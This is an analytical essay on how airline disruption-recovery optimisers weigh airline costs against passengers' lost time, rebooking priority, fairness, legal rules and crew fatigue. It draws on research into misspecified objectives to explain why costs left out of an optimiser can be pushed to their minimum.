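Estimates disagree about whether delays cost airlines or passengers more. The Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress calculated that domestic delays in 2007 cost airlines $19 billion and passengers up to $12 billion. Unger's *Flight Delays Cost Passengers $16.7 Billion ... Yes, Billion* reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, put the total for the same year at about $32 billion, with $16.7 billion falling on passengers and $8.3 billion on airlines. A third estimate, *Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026), comes from IATA, the airlines' global trade body, and covers only delays that IATA attributes to air traffic control.

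| Estimate | Airlines | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Economic Committee, US, 2007 | $19 billion | up to $12 billion |
| Berkeley researchers, US, 2007 | $8.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| IATA, Europe, 2015–2025 | €10.9 billion | €6.6 billion |

Estimates of the passengers' share depend heavily on whether they include cancellations and missed connections. The Berkeley researchers included them. The Joint Economic Committee said that its own figure could be too low because of them. IATA leaves out cancellations caused by strikes. Its figures also imply that it valued passengers' time at roughly €23 per hour of flight delay. That is close to the €22.34 it uses for personal travel and well below the €54.56 it uses for business travel, so the total appears to include little or nothing for the longer delays of passengers who missed connections. IATA's equivalent American study, *Air traffic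 control delays in the US*, explicitly excludes knock-on passenger delays.

No public record shows which flights each American passenger took, so Barnhart, Fearing and Vaze (2014) built a statistical model to reconstruct the journeys in *Modeling Passenger Travel and Delays in the National Air Transportation System*. They conclude that cancellations and missed connections cause significant passenger delay, which flight-based measures miss. *Analysis of Passenger Delays and the Tarmac Delay Rule*, a 2015 presentation by Barnhart, Fearing and colleagues, lists estimates of the annual cost to passengers ranging from $5 billion to $12 billion.

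Airlines for America's *Data & Statistics*, published by the US airlines' trade body, puts the direct cost of operating an aircraft in 2024 at $100.76 a minute and values passengers' time at $47 an hour. With 129 passengers on board, a minute of their combined time is worth about as much as a minute of operating the aircraft. A delay at the gate costs the airline less, because the aircraft burns very little fuel there, but passengers lose just as much time.

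### Whether the airline's bill already protects passengers

Many of these differences would matter little if market pressure made airlines treat passengers' losses as their own. The argument that it does so has five premises:

1. Passengers who suffer a disruption blame the airline and remember it.
2. They will fly again and can choose another airline.
3. Enough of them switch, or fly less, to cost the airline revenue.
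4. The airline estimates that loss and includes it in its objective function.
5. The loss, together with care and compensation, grows in line with the harm to passengers.

If all five are true, a plan that minimises the airline's bill also limits the harm to passengers, so the optimiser doesn't need a separate weight for their lost time.

There is good evidence that passengers remember delays. The University of Westminster describes a 2012 study by Ferrer and colleagues, who followed 348,468 customers of a large international airline for 29 months. They compared people who had been delayed by more than an hour in one three-month period, and at no other time, with similar customers. Members of the airline's frequent-flyer programme made 0.58 fewer trips after one delay and 1.14 fewer after two. The effect lasted for the rest of the study.

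Delays also lower fares. A 2008 study by Forbes, which the University of Westminster also cites, found that fares fell by an average of $1.42 for direct passengers for each additional minute of delay, and by up to $2.44 on competitive routes. Both figures exceed the $0.78 a minute implied by the US airlines' current value of passengers' time, so airlines on those routes seem to have lost at least as much revenue as the wasted time was worth. However, they lost it over the long run, as flights became less punctual. An optimiser choosing today's plan won't account for that loss unless someone converts it into a price for today's delays.

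The argument is weaker on a route with one carrier. An unhappy passenger there can only take another form of transport or stay at home, so the airline loses less revenue by treating that passenger badly. The University of Westminster accepts that airlines' and passengers' interests may differ where an airline has market power. An airline that applied one goodwill price across its network would still protect these passengers. If it estimated goodwill separately for each route, its objective function would give them less weight because they can't switch to another airline.

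Infrequent flyers are at a similar disadvantage. In the study by Ferrer and colleagues, customers outside the frequent-flyer programme made 0.17 fewer trips after one delay, less than a third of the reduction among members. They flew less to begin with, and the proportional reduction was the same in both groups, so the delay put them off just as much. An airline that values goodwill by lost revenue will therefore assign a lower cost to delaying them, which can affect who gets the last seat. Price-sensitive travellers may also count for less. In a 2005 survey, more than 75% of passengers on low-cost airlines said that the fare was their main reason for choosing one, so a delay may have little effect on which airline they book.

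Compensation could fill the gap, because the law sets the amount without regard to loyalty or competition. But passengers have to claim it, and in 2013 the European Commission reported airline data showing that only 5–10% of those entitled did. The figure is old, and the Commission expected it to rise slowly as passengers became more aware of their rights and commercial firms helped them claim. Passengers also have several years to claim, so claims arrive late. Davies and colleagues give this delay as one reason they cannot yet measure what OPSD's passenger solver has saved.

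The claim rate can change the optimiser's decision. If 10% of eligible passengers claim, a €250 entitlement costs the airline an expected €25 per person, below the €60 at which holding the flight became cheaper in the earlier example. Under the same law, the optimiser would then hold the flight for the late passengers if its objective assumed full claims, but not if it used expected payments. An airline that wants to minimise its cash costs has a reason to use expected payments.

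At least some airlines estimate goodwill and include it. OPSD includes it. However, the University of Westminster found almost no published figures for it, and airlines cannot easily check their estimates because customers who leave seldom explain why.

### Spending on fuel to save connections

The best quantitative support for the market argument comes from Marla, Vaaben and Barnhart (2011), in *Integrated Disruption Management and Flight Planning to Trade off Delays*. They gave a recovery optimiser the extra option of flying a late long-haul aircraft faster, which burns more fuel but may get passengers to the hub in time for their next flights. The optimiser could also hold connecting flights for up to 15 minutes.

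One flight, scheduled to take 454 minutes, was leaving an hour late. At normal speed it would have burned $53,776 of fuel and cost the airline $103,337 in passenger delays. Flying the route in 424 minutes raised the fuel cost to $61,651 but cut the passenger cost to $38,362, because many people made their connections. The total fell by about $57,000. Pilots at this airline could already speed up, but only enough to cut the flight to 442 minutes. That would have added $2,186 in fuel and saved only $1,327 in passenger costs, because the aircraft would still have arrived too late for most connections.

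The researchers then simulated 60 sets of delays at a large European airline, using records from 2008. They compared their method with one that repaired the aircraft schedule without considering passengers or changing speeds. When they weighted the results by how often each kind of delay occurred, the new method cut passenger disruptions by 66–83%. Fuel burn rose by about 0.15%, and the airline's total cost fell by 5.7–5.9%. The ranges reflect different limits on how long connecting flights could wait.

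These results depended on the airline's own estimate of its passenger costs, which was $1.09 for each minute of a passenger's delay, including rebooking and goodwill. That is $65.40 an hour, well above the $37.56 the researchers used to value passengers' time. For this airline, at least, minimising the bill gave passengers' time more weight than the standard economic value would have.

However, the average hides a large difference between short and long delays. Marla and colleagues grouped the disruptions by the longest delay among long-haul flights arriving at the hub.

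| Longest delay | Share of disruptions | Reduction in passenger disruptions | Airline's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 18% | 82–99% | 1.6–1.7% |
| 20 to 50 minutes | 28% | 61–87% | −0.1 to 0.4% |
| 50 to 120 minutes | 25% | 57–81% | 1.1–1.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 29% | 69–72% | about 18% |

About nine-tenths of the airline's average saving came from delays of more than two hours. For delays of 20 to 50 minutes, passengers still gained a great deal, but the airline gained almost nothing. The airline saved the most on these delays, 0.35%, when no connecting flight waited, which prevented 61% of passenger disruptions. Letting connecting flights wait up to ten minutes prevented 87%, but turned the saving into a loss of 0.08%. An airline that considered only its own costs would have chosen not to hold connecting flights, but the difference in cost is so small that a modest extra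 weight on passengers' time would reverse that choice.

The study has other limits. Its flight delays came from June and July, but its passenger bookings came from two weeks in November, so the researchers had to match days with similar schedules. They left out crews. The baseline ignored passengers, so the 66–83% figure does not measure the improvement over an airline whose controllers already protect connections. One of the researchers worked for Jeppesen, whose flight-planning software supplied the fuel figures.

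In a further test, the optimiser could adjust flight speeds as before, but its objective function left out passengers' losses. Compared with the baseline, the airline's total cost fell by almost 5%, while its passenger delay costs rose by an average of 15% and more than doubled after the shortest delays. Adjusting flight speeds reliably helped passengers only when the objective function included their losses.

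### When leaving something out does serious harm

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this problem in general terms in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these features.

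The first result is that if the machine keeps improving its objective until it settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its floor, because any amount above the floor uses resources that the machine could use for the features it counts. The second result gives the condition under which the person's losses have no limit as the floors get lower. For any level of overall value, the set of states that reach that level and that the available resources allow must be closed and bounded. Under this condition, no surplus of the counted features can make up for an endless decline in an omitted one.

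When applied to an airline, the theorem has implications for passengers only if the person in the model represents everyone affected, and in that case its conditions are only partly met. If the person instead represents an airline that cares only about profit, an objective that ignores delays the airline doesn't pay for omits nothing the airline values.

The theorem assumes that the features are missing from the objective altogether. Passengers' time usually has an indirect price, through compensation, care and goodwill. The theorem therefore applies most directly to losses with no price at all, such as a short delay to someone who will never fly with the airline again. It does not show that an underpriced loss must reach its worst possible level.

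Reducing passengers' lost time and reducing the airline's bill compete for limited resources once the optimiser has found every change that helps both sides. Until then, the airline and its passengers can gain together, as they did when Marla and colleagues sped up badly delayed flights. After medium delays, however, preventing more missed connections eventually cost the airline money.

The condition for unlimited losses does not hold on a single day of operations. The number of passengers is fixed, most of them eventually travel or get their money back, and the law requires airlines to look after them while they wait. Even the worst plan, cancelling every journey, would do terrible but limited harm. The optimiser also does not normally reach the end point that the first result describes, because it chooses among separate schedules and stops when time runs out, and at SWISS a controller must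 then be persuaded to accept its plan. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for losses that are given zero weight, though it does not reliably predict how badly passengers will fare. It also suggests that a faster and more thorough optimiser could make the same omission more harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine can leave the omitted features unchanged, or people can keep revising its objective as they see the results. OPSD's developers do something like the second when they calibrate costs with controllers. However, controllers see the disruption from the control centre and may never learn how a late arrival affected the passenger.

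Later work qualifies the warning. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues asked when a simplified objective is safe, meaning that improving it can never make the true objective worse. They found that this is almost never the case when a machine can choose any random mixture of actions, unless one of the objectives is trivial. When the machine chooses from a finite set of policies, safe and useful pairs of objectives always exist. An airline has a finite number of schedules, so a safe simplification may exist, but nothing guarantees that the airline's bill is one. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues showed that stopping the optimisation early can prevent the harm if designers know roughly how far the simplified objective differs from the true one. Recovery optimisers stop early because a flight is about to leave,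 which doesn't provide the same assurance.

### Costs to people who aren't on the aircraft

Even an objective that priced every passenger's time correctly would leave out costs to other people. Emissions are the clearest case, because they are already partly priced through fuel. By January 2025, OPSD's Schedule Optimizer had avoided 14.7 kilotonnes of CO₂ by saving fuel. Speeding up to rescue connections increases emissions. In the example above, the faster flight would have burned about 7.5 extra tonnes of fuel and emitted roughly 24 extra tonnes of CO₂. At two cents a kilogram, the carbon price in the 121-flight experiments, this would add about $470 to the cost of a plan that saves $57,000. The optimiser would still choose that plan, but a higher carbon price could change closer decisions. *The cost of delay to air transport in Europe* argues that air traffic managers should include emissions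 when they calculate the cost of delay.

A late aircraft can also delay other airlines by occupying a gate or landing slot they need, and the cost of that delay does not appear on the first airline's bill. Marla and colleagues assume that a landing slot will be free whenever a retimed flight arrives, so the savings they report do not account for these delays. Counting lost goodwill has the opposite effect and overstates the loss to the industry. When a passenger switches to a competitor, the first airline counts a loss, although most of the money stays within the industry.

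Small communities may have the least protection. A flight to a small town often carries few people, so the airline owes little compensation and loses little goodwill by cancelling it. If it is the only flight that day, cancelling it cuts the town's air link and also harms people waiting for a visitor, a doctor or a delivery. An objective function that counts only booked passengers leaves these people out.

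## Which passengers are rebooked first

When a cancellation strands more passengers than there are empty seats on later flights, the recovery optimiser has to choose who gets those seats. Any difference between two passengers' costs in the objective function can decide which of them travels first.

OPSD makes this choice by reservation, meaning one or more people who booked together, such as a family. It begins with a fast heuristic, a shortcut that finds a reasonable plan without searching for the best one. According to Davies and colleagues, the heuristic reroutes reservations "in order of importance", trying each one's original itinerary first. If the result isn't good enough, two slower solvers use it as a starting point and look for a cheaper plan. Davies and colleagues do not explain how OPSD measures importance, but they do publish the formula for rerouting. In simplified notation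 it is:

rerouting cost = Σ C(r) × z(r) + Σ A(r, f, k) × y(r, f, k)

Here z(r) is 1 if reservation r ends up without a journey and 0 if it doesn't, and C(r) is the cost of cancelling that journey. y(r, f, k) is 1 if the reservation has seats in cabin k on flight f, and A(r, f, k) is the cost of putting it there, for example after a downgrade. The passengers in a cabin can't outnumber its seats.

Ranking reservations and minimising this cost can give different results. Suppose three seats are left. Stranding a lone traveller costs €900, and stranding a family of three costs €2,100, or €700 each. If the heuristic measures importance by cost per person, it seats the lone traveller first. The family no longer fits, so two seats stay empty and the plan costs €2,100. Minimising the total cost would seat the family instead, and the plan would cost €900.

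### Passenger characteristics in OPSD

Davies and colleagues write that disability, nationality and frequent-flyer status can bring "specific constraints and cost implications", and that many passengers travel in groups.

Two of these factors change how long a passenger needs between flights. People without an EU passport usually need longer when they enter or leave the Schengen area, Europe's zone without routine internal border checks, because they must queue at immigration. Frequent flyers can usually use priority security lanes, so they can make tighter connections. Davies and colleagues don't specify whether disability affects connection time, cost or both.

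Connection time can determine who gets a seat, even though it isn't a way of ranking passengers. If the next flight leaves in 50 minutes and a passenger needs 60 to make the connection, the seat goes to somebody else, however costly it is to leave that passenger behind. The Lufthansa Group can shorten some connections by driving passengers straight to their next gate, but it has only a few vehicles for this and reserves them for "important passenger connections".

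Passengers differ in priority because their costs differ. Frequent flyers probably have higher costs because of goodwill. A group's size can raise or lower its priority, since cancelling a larger group's journey affects more people but rebooking it takes more seats. Nationality has no obvious effect on the cost of a delay, and the only example Davies and colleagues give for it is the immigration queue.

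### Three passengers and one seat

Airlines could rank stranded passengers in many other ways. Seven possible rules are:

- **Equal weight per minute:** minimise the sum of everyone's delays.
- **Weight by fare:** multiply each passenger's delay by the fare they paid, then minimise the sum.
- **Weight by future revenue:** multiply each delay by the revenue the airline expects to lose for every hour of it, then minimise the sum.
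- **Weight by value of time:** multiply each delay by what an hour is worth to that passenger, then minimise the sum.
- **First disrupted, first rebooked:** offer seats in the order in which passengers lost their original flights.
- **Smallest worst delay:** minimise the longest delay that anyone suffers.
- **Priority for need:** seat members of a protected group first, and use another rule to choose among people with equal priority.

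In a hypothetical case, an airline has cancelled its 08:00 and 14:00 flights to the same city. One seat is free on the 15:00 flight, and the 18:00 and 20:00 flights have plenty of room. Three people want the 15:00 seat. One is a consultant who flies every week. Another is going on holiday and uses a powered wheelchair, which doesn't fit in the hold of the 18:00 aircraft. The third rarely flies and bought an expensive ticket the night before to attend a funeral.

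| | Consultant | Wheelchair user | Mourner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flight | 14:00 | 14:00 | 08:00 |
| Delay with the seat | 1 hour | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| Delay without it | 4 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Fare | €150 | €80 | €500 |
| Future revenue lost per hour of delay | €30 | €3 | €3 |
| Value of an hour | €50 | €20 | €20 |

The next table shows each passenger's score under each rule. For the four rules that add up delays, the score is how much the total falls if that passenger gets the seat.

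| Rule | Consultant | Wheelchair user | Mourner | Who gets the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per minute | 3 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours | Wheelchair user |
| Weight by fare | 450 | 400 | 1,500 | Mourner |
| Weight by future revenue | €90 | €15 | €9 | Consultant |
| Weight by value of time | €150 | €100 | €60 | Consultant |
| First disrupted, first rebooked | 14:00 | 14:00 | 08:00 | Mourner |
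| Smallest worst delay (longest delay left) | 10 hours | 10 hours | 7 hours | Mourner |
| Priority for need | No | Yes | No | Wheelchair user |

### Arguments for and against each rule

Giving every minute of delay equal weight values every passenger's time equally, and the airline needs no personal information beyond the itinerary. However, a mourner's tenth hour of delay then counts no more than a consultant's second hour.

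In *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2011), Vazirani proposes allocating landing times through a market. Airlines would pay a going rate to reduce the delay of particular flights, so "whoever pays gets smaller delays". Vazirani argues that airlines are the best judges of which delays matter, and that such a market could suit travellers with very different budgets and needs for punctuality. The same reasoning could support ranking passengers by fare, but a fare is a poor measure of what someone would pay for priority. The mourner paid €500 because the funeral was at short notice, and was not offered a place in the rebooking queue as part of the price. An airline that sold priority openly would avoid this objection, though it would still favour people with more money.

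Ranking passengers by future revenue protects the customers whose fares do most to keep the airline in business. But it measures harm to the airline rather than to passengers. The consultant's score is six times the wheelchair user's, even though the wheelchair user loses five hours and the consultant loses three.

Economists would defend the value-of-time rule because it gives the seat to the person for whom an early arrival is worth most. In practice an airline would have to use averages, such as the separate rates for business and personal travel that EUROCONTROL recommends. A trip to a funeral counts as personal travel, so the mourner's time gets the lower rate, even though few people would pay more than the mourner to arrive sooner. Even an accurate value for each passenger would depend partly on income, because richer people can afford to pay more to save the same hour.

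Rebooking people in the order in which they lost their flights is easy to explain and check, and passengers can't use wealth or status to move up. But the order may have little to do with how much each passenger gains from a seat. A mourner who lost their flight first would still be rebooked first, even if the seat saved them only ten minutes.

Minimising the worst delay has the same weakness, since it would also give the mourner a seat that saved ten minutes and leave the wheelchair user to wait five more hours. It is appealing because it protects the person who would otherwise fare worst, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. That protection matters more as delays grow, for example when a passenger faces a night at the airport.

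Need is a strong reason for priority because the same delay can harm some people much more than others. A child travelling alone can't safely be left to find a hotel, and a disabled passenger may find the terminal difficult to use. But somebody has to decide what counts as need, and passengers have to disclose it. The airline probably knows that one passenger uses a wheelchair, because its staff have to load it, but it has no record that another is travelling to a funeral. Counting urgent family events as need might put the second passenger first, but it would also give others a reason to make false claims.

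An airline can combine these rules. It could seat disabled passengers and children travelling alone first, then minimise total delay among the rest, giving extra weight to long delays.

### The price of fairness

Helping the person who is worst off can reduce the total benefit to passengers. Economists and operations researchers call the proportion lost the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (largest possible total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) ÷ largest possible total benefit

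In the example, seating the wheelchair user saves five hours and seating the mourner saves three. Minimising the worst delay means seating the mourner, which reduces the hours saved by 40% but raises the three passengers' total delay by only 13%, from 15 hours to 17. The price of fairness depends on what counts as the benefit, so the percentage means little without that definition.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the measure in 2011, according to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025). Their later paper, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), studies a family of rules that maximise

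Σ u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α)

where u is the benefit to each party and α sets how strongly the rule favours those with less. When α is 0, the rule maximises the plain total. As α rises, an extra unit of benefit counts for less if it goes to someone who already has a lot. When α is 1, the formula no longer works and the rule adds up logarithms instead. As α grows without limit, only the party with the smallest benefit matters.

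Bertsimas and colleagues tested these rules by using them to divide delays among airlines. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration assigns take-off and landing slots roughly in the order of the original schedule, a practice called ration by schedule. The researchers modelled about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports, on two days when weather severely disrupted traffic. They defined each airline's benefit as the reduction in its delays compared with ration by schedule, and counted each minute of delay in the air as 1.5 minutes of delay on the ground.

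The next table compares the plan that saved the most delay with the plan that maximised the benefit to the airline that gained least. In these tests, the second plan benefited all four airlines equally.

| What the plan measured | Day | Largest saving | Saving when shared equally | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delay | 13 May 2005 | 4,230 minutes | 3,870 minutes | 9% |
| Flight delay | 27 July 2006 | 3,338 minutes | 3,150 minutes | 6% |
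| Passenger delay | 13 May 2005 | 575,700 minutes | 397,800 minutes | 31% |
| Passenger delay | 27 July 2006 | 445,600 minutes | 326,400 minutes | 27% |

Treating the airlines fairly reduced efficiency much more when the researchers counted passengers. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many people per flight as the other two, so the most efficient plan gave them the entire saving on both days. Sharing it equally meant speeding up flights that carried fewer people.

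A compromise setting, with α at 0.5, amounts to adding up the square roots of the airlines' benefits. Its plans gave up 14–15% of the possible saving in passenger delay, about half as much as full protection for the worst-off airline did. The airline that gained least went from nothing to just over half of an equal share.

These figures describe fairness among airlines and don't apply to passengers on one airline. If two airlines benefit equally, each passenger on the larger one gets less. Bertsimas and colleagues also calculated a worst-case limit on the price of fairness, but for any fixed α above 0 it approaches 100% as the number of parties grows, so it offers little guidance for hundreds of stranded passengers. The calculation also assumes that benefits can vary continuously, but seats can't be divided. In the invented case, two of the three people save no time whoever gets the seat,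 so a rule that maximises the smallest time saving couldn't determine who should get it. The rule in the earlier table avoids this problem by comparing final delays.

An airline could rerun the optimiser on past disruptions with different priority rules to measure how much each rule would add to the total for its own passengers. If protecting the people with the longest delays added only a little, efficiency would be a weak reason not to protect them.

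### Legal limits on priority

US law regulates boarding priority when an airline has sold too many tickets for a flight. Under eCFR's *Part 250—Oversales*, as it stood in August 2026, the airline must first ask for volunteers to give up their seats for compensation. If too few come forward, it must follow priority rules that an average passenger can understand. Those rules must not give anyone an "undue or unreasonable preference" or put anyone at an unjust disadvantage. They may take account of check-in time, seat assignments, fares, frequent-flyer status, disability and whether a child is travelling alone. The airline must explain its rules in writing to anyone it turns away and to anyone who asks at its airport ticket desks or gates.

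On oversold flights, which have more passengers with confirmed reservations than seats, US regulators let airlines base priority on fare and loyalty, as long as the preference is not unreasonable. The rules for oversold flights don't set an order for giving out empty seats after a cancellation, although general bans on discrimination may still apply.

The rules apply if the airline confirms stranded passengers on a flight that is already full, because that flight is then oversold. On a domestic flight, a passenger who loses a seat involuntarily and arrives more than two hours late is generally entitled to at least four times the one-way fare or $2,150, whichever is lower. Once a passenger has checked in on time and staff have accepted the boarding pass, the airline can remove them only for reasons such as safety or disruptive behaviour. People who already hold seats therefore have much stronger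 protection than those whose flights the airline has cancelled.

Offering stranded passengers money to volunteer for a later flight could also help after a cancellation. In a 2008 document on govinfo, the US Department of Transportation described volunteering as one of the ways its rules share out the risk of losing a seat. The consultant might accept €200 while the mourner might refuse any sum, which would reveal an urgency that the booking system can't detect. However, poorer passengers might accept less for the same wait, and collecting offers takes time.

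Article 11 of *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004), the European Union's regulation on air passengers' rights, known as EU261, obliges airlines to "give priority to carrying" people with reduced mobility, anyone accompanying them, their certified service dogs, and unaccompanied children. The regulation defines reduced mobility broadly, including temporary and intellectual disabilities and limitations caused by age, if the passenger needs special attention. The UK has kept the article, *Persons with reduced mobility or special needs*, in its own law.

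Article 11 doesn't state whether this priority covers rebooking after a cancellation. The natural reading is that it does, because the duty isn't limited to particular kinds of disruption. But the article mentions cancellations only in its second paragraph, which entitles the same passengers to care, such as meals and accommodation, as soon as possible. It also doesn't specify how much priority they should have. An optimiser that treated the duty as a hard constraint could not give a suitable seat to anyone else while a protected passenger was waiting for one. OPSD's published rerouting formula has no such constraint. Its developers could give protected passengers higher costs, but a large enough group of other travellers might still outweigh them.

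The European Union has also been revising EU261, and the European Parliament (2026) announced the upgrade to passengers' rights on 7 July 2026. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/… amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026), which explain its aims, airlines often offer rerouting only on their own flights but should propose other carriers, routes, airports or forms of transport where these would be faster. More available seats would mean fewer conflicts over priority, but the recitals on rerouting don't rank the passengers who compete for those seats.

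Even a clear priority for disabled passengers can fail if the software has no record of who is travelling together. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) points out that disabled people can't always confirm a personal assistant when they book, so the two may have separate tickets. OPSD reroutes by reservation, so unless the airline links the two bookings, the optimiser could find a seat for the passenger but not for the assistant.

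## Crews as a constraint and as a cost

Disruptions can also make pilots and cabin crew work hours longer than planned, miss a day off or spend an unexpected night in a hotel. Recovery optimisers deal with these losses mainly through hard constraints on working hours and rest. Within those limits, KLM's objective function gives crews no weight, and OPSD's usually gives them very little.

### Legal and contractual limits

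Regulation (EU) No 83/2014 limits crew duties in Europe. A duty is a series of flights between two rest periods. As de Bruin and colleagues explain, its maximum length depends on how many flights it contains, and the minimum rest afterwards depends on the preceding duty. If a crew must rest for at least as long as it has just worked, finishing two hours late in the evening delays its earliest start the next day by four hours, because its rest begins two hours later and must last two hours longer. Many earlier recovery programs did not account for this effect because they assumed a fixed rest length or did not plan far enough ahead.

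The US equivalent for airline pilots, Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, sets daily limits that depend on when the duty starts and how many flights it includes. Both sets of rules let a captain agree to exceed the daily limit, normally by up to two hours, when something unforeseen happens. The captain may refuse, so it makes sense for an optimiser to plan within the ordinary limit.

Labour agreements add further rules. In the Lufthansa Group, these rules differ between airlines and even between groups of crew at the same airline, and Davies and colleagues say the full set fills several books. Each airline can write its rules as a small program, which OPSD runs to check every trip it considers for a crew. A clause that a union has negotiated can then bind the optimiser as firmly as the law does. The airlines revise some of these rules every year or two, as regulations and labour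 agreements change.

Constraints can protect private life as well as rest. KLM's program treats a pilot on leave as unavailable, so it can't cancel a holiday to save a flight, but it doesn't protect a free evening after work.

Some crew rules mainly protect the schedule. OPSD tries to keep a crew together throughout a day's work, because if six people from one late flight were due on six different flights, they could delay all six.

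### Breaking the limits during the search

KLM's program temporarily allows schedules that breach the duty and rest limits while it searches, because the airline's schedule is so dense that moving a flight to another crew often creates a new conflict. A search that considered only legal schedules would have few changes to try.

The program applies the growing penalty to each minute that a duty is too long or a rest is too short. In a hypothetical case, a schedule keeps a crew at work 40 minutes too long, and the only other remedy found so far is a cancellation costing €20,000. At €10 a minute, the penalty is €400, so the program can leave the breach in place while it looks for another crew. At €1,000 a minute, the penalty is €40,000, and cancelling becomes cheaper.

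To repair a breach, the program picks the first or last flight of the duty and tries to give it to another crew, delay it or cancel it. The rising penalty makes a breach unlikely to remain in the final schedule but does not rule one out. De Bruin and colleagues state that the airline is not allowed to operate a schedule that contains a breach.

This penalty applies only when a plan breaks a limit, so it adds nothing to the cost of a legal plan, however tiring that plan is for the pilots.

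### What OPSD counts as a crew cost

OPSD usually counts the changes a plan makes to crew members' rosters (their individual work schedules). According to Davies and colleagues, fewer changes are better because crew members generally prefer to avoid them and a controller has to review and carry out each one.

They describe the resulting costs as "very small" compared with those for aircraft and passengers, because they don't usually want to spend much more on operations, or treat passengers worse, to spare crews a change. If two plans have the same aircraft and passenger costs, OPSD chooses the one with fewer roster changes. At an invented cost of €1 per change, it would still choose a plan with 100 extra changes if that plan saved €101 elsewhere.

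The mathematical description of OPSD also lists possible crew costs for cancelling a trip, switching aircraft during a trip and using duty periods. Calling in reserve crew can also carry a cost. None of these costs directly measures how tired crew members are or whether the same people keep having their plans upset.

The Schedule Optimizer, which reassigns aircraft after the day's disruptions, ranks crews lower still. Its stated goal is to minimise aircraft costs and penalties for tight turnarounds first, and then crew costs. Taken literally, this means that saving one franc in fuel outranks any improvement for crews. The program begins with plans that move few flights to a different type of aircraft, mainly because such plans are more likely to be legal. This also limits the disruption to crews.

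### Legal hours, fatigue, private life and pay

Crews can lose out in four ways that an optimiser needs to treat separately:

- **Legality** is whether their hours and rest comply with the rules.
- **Fatigue** is how tired they are. Two legal duties of the same length can differ greatly if one runs through the night.
- **Private life** covers lost evenings, days off and nights at home.
- **Pay** is what they earn for the extra work or inconvenience.

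Suppose two plans have identical aircraft and passenger costs. Plan A keeps thirty crews at work until their legal limit and leaves them away from home overnight. Plan B gets them home two hours before the limit. With six people in each crew, the choice affects 180 people.

| | Plan A | Plan B | KLM's objective | OPSD's usual objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Legal | Legal | No difference | No difference |
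| Fatigue | Work to the limit | Finish two hours earlier | Not counted | Not counted |
| Private life | 180 unplanned nights away | Home that night | Not counted | Counted only as roster changes |
| Pay | Possible extra pay | Normal pay | No separate term | Counted only if the airline adds it |

KLM's formula gives the plans the same cost. Its search always accepts a change that leaves the cost the same, so the choice between them would be random. The program requires each pilot to be in the originally planned place at the end of the 72-hour recovery period, but a pilot could still spend a night away before then.

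OPSD would choose whichever plan changed fewer rosters. That might be Plan B, since an unplanned night away is likely to disrupt the next day's work. But suppose the airline can get the thirty crews home only by sending thirty others to finish their flights. With six people in each crew, Plan B could change 360 rosters and Plan A only 180, so OPSD would choose Plan A even though it was harder on crews. Counting roster changes is a reasonable way to measure disruption to private life, but a poor way to measure fatigue.

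### Whether to use a limit or a price

A duty limit protects crews more firmly than a penalty because the optimiser cannot break it to save money. If breaking the limit instead carried a fixed penalty of €10,000, an optimiser would break it whenever that avoided a €20,000 cancellation. It would do so most often on days when many flights are at risk and crews are already under strain.

The drawback is that the final legal hour of a duty carries no penalty, so the optimiser can use it for even a trivial saving elsewhere. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a thorough optimiser pushes whatever its objective omits down to the lowest permitted level. For crews, that is the legal minimum rest. An airline won't push every crew that far, because longer duties don't always help, but a better optimiser will find more of the cases where they do.

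There is a serious argument for giving long crew days a low weight in the optimiser. If a crew stopped work two hours before its limit and no replacement was available, 150 passengers might spend the night at an airport to spare six employees a long day. Crews are also paid and can bargain through a union, while passengers have little say in how an airline sets the weights.

However, passengers also benefit from rested crews, most obviously because tired pilots make more mistakes. Spare duty time also helps if something else goes wrong. De Bruin and colleagues note that crews generally have less duty time left later in the day, which can limit the airline's options for delaying flights. An optimiser that assigns no cost to using spare duty time may use it up in the afternoon, leaving the airline to cancel flights in the evening.

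An airline can keep the legal limit and add a price that rises as a crew approaches it. One possible formula is:

fatigue cost = w × Σ max(0, h − (L − 2))²

Here h is the number of hours a crew works, L is its legal limit and w is the weight. With w at €50, a crew that finishes two hours before the limit adds nothing, one that finishes an hour before it adds €50 and one that works to the limit adds €200. Plan A would cost €6,000 more than Plan B, so the optimiser would choose Plan B unless Plan A saved more than €6,000 elsewhere. Under either plan, no crew could work past its legal limit.

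Hours worked are only a rough guide to fatigue, which also depends on sleep and the time of day. In *Airline crew pairing with fatigue* (2017), Yildiz, Gzara and Elhedhli build a model of alertness into the planning of crews' trips. Their method is for advance planning, when an airline has far more time to compute than during a disruption.

Fairness among crew members needs a different term, because a plan can keep everyone rested and still cancel the same person's days off every month. An optimiser could square each person's number of recent disruptions and add up the results. Three disruptions would score nine if they all fell on one person, but three if they fell on three different people. The airline would have to decide how far back to count and whether a lost day off is worse than a late finish.

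Airlines can add such terms to OPSD without anyone rebuilding the solver, because they can supply their own formulas for the cost of a trip, just as they supply their own rules. But the airlines have chosen to give crews low priority, and a fatigue cost as small as OPSD's usual crew costs would rarely change a plan.

### How premium pay creates a price

A labour contract can require the airline to pay crews extra for reassignment. Part of the crews' loss then becomes a cost to the airline, which even an optimiser designed to maximise profit should count. If the contract paid €200 to everyone kept away overnight, Plan A would cost the airline an extra €36,000. The two plans would no longer tie, provided the airline included the payments in the objective function.

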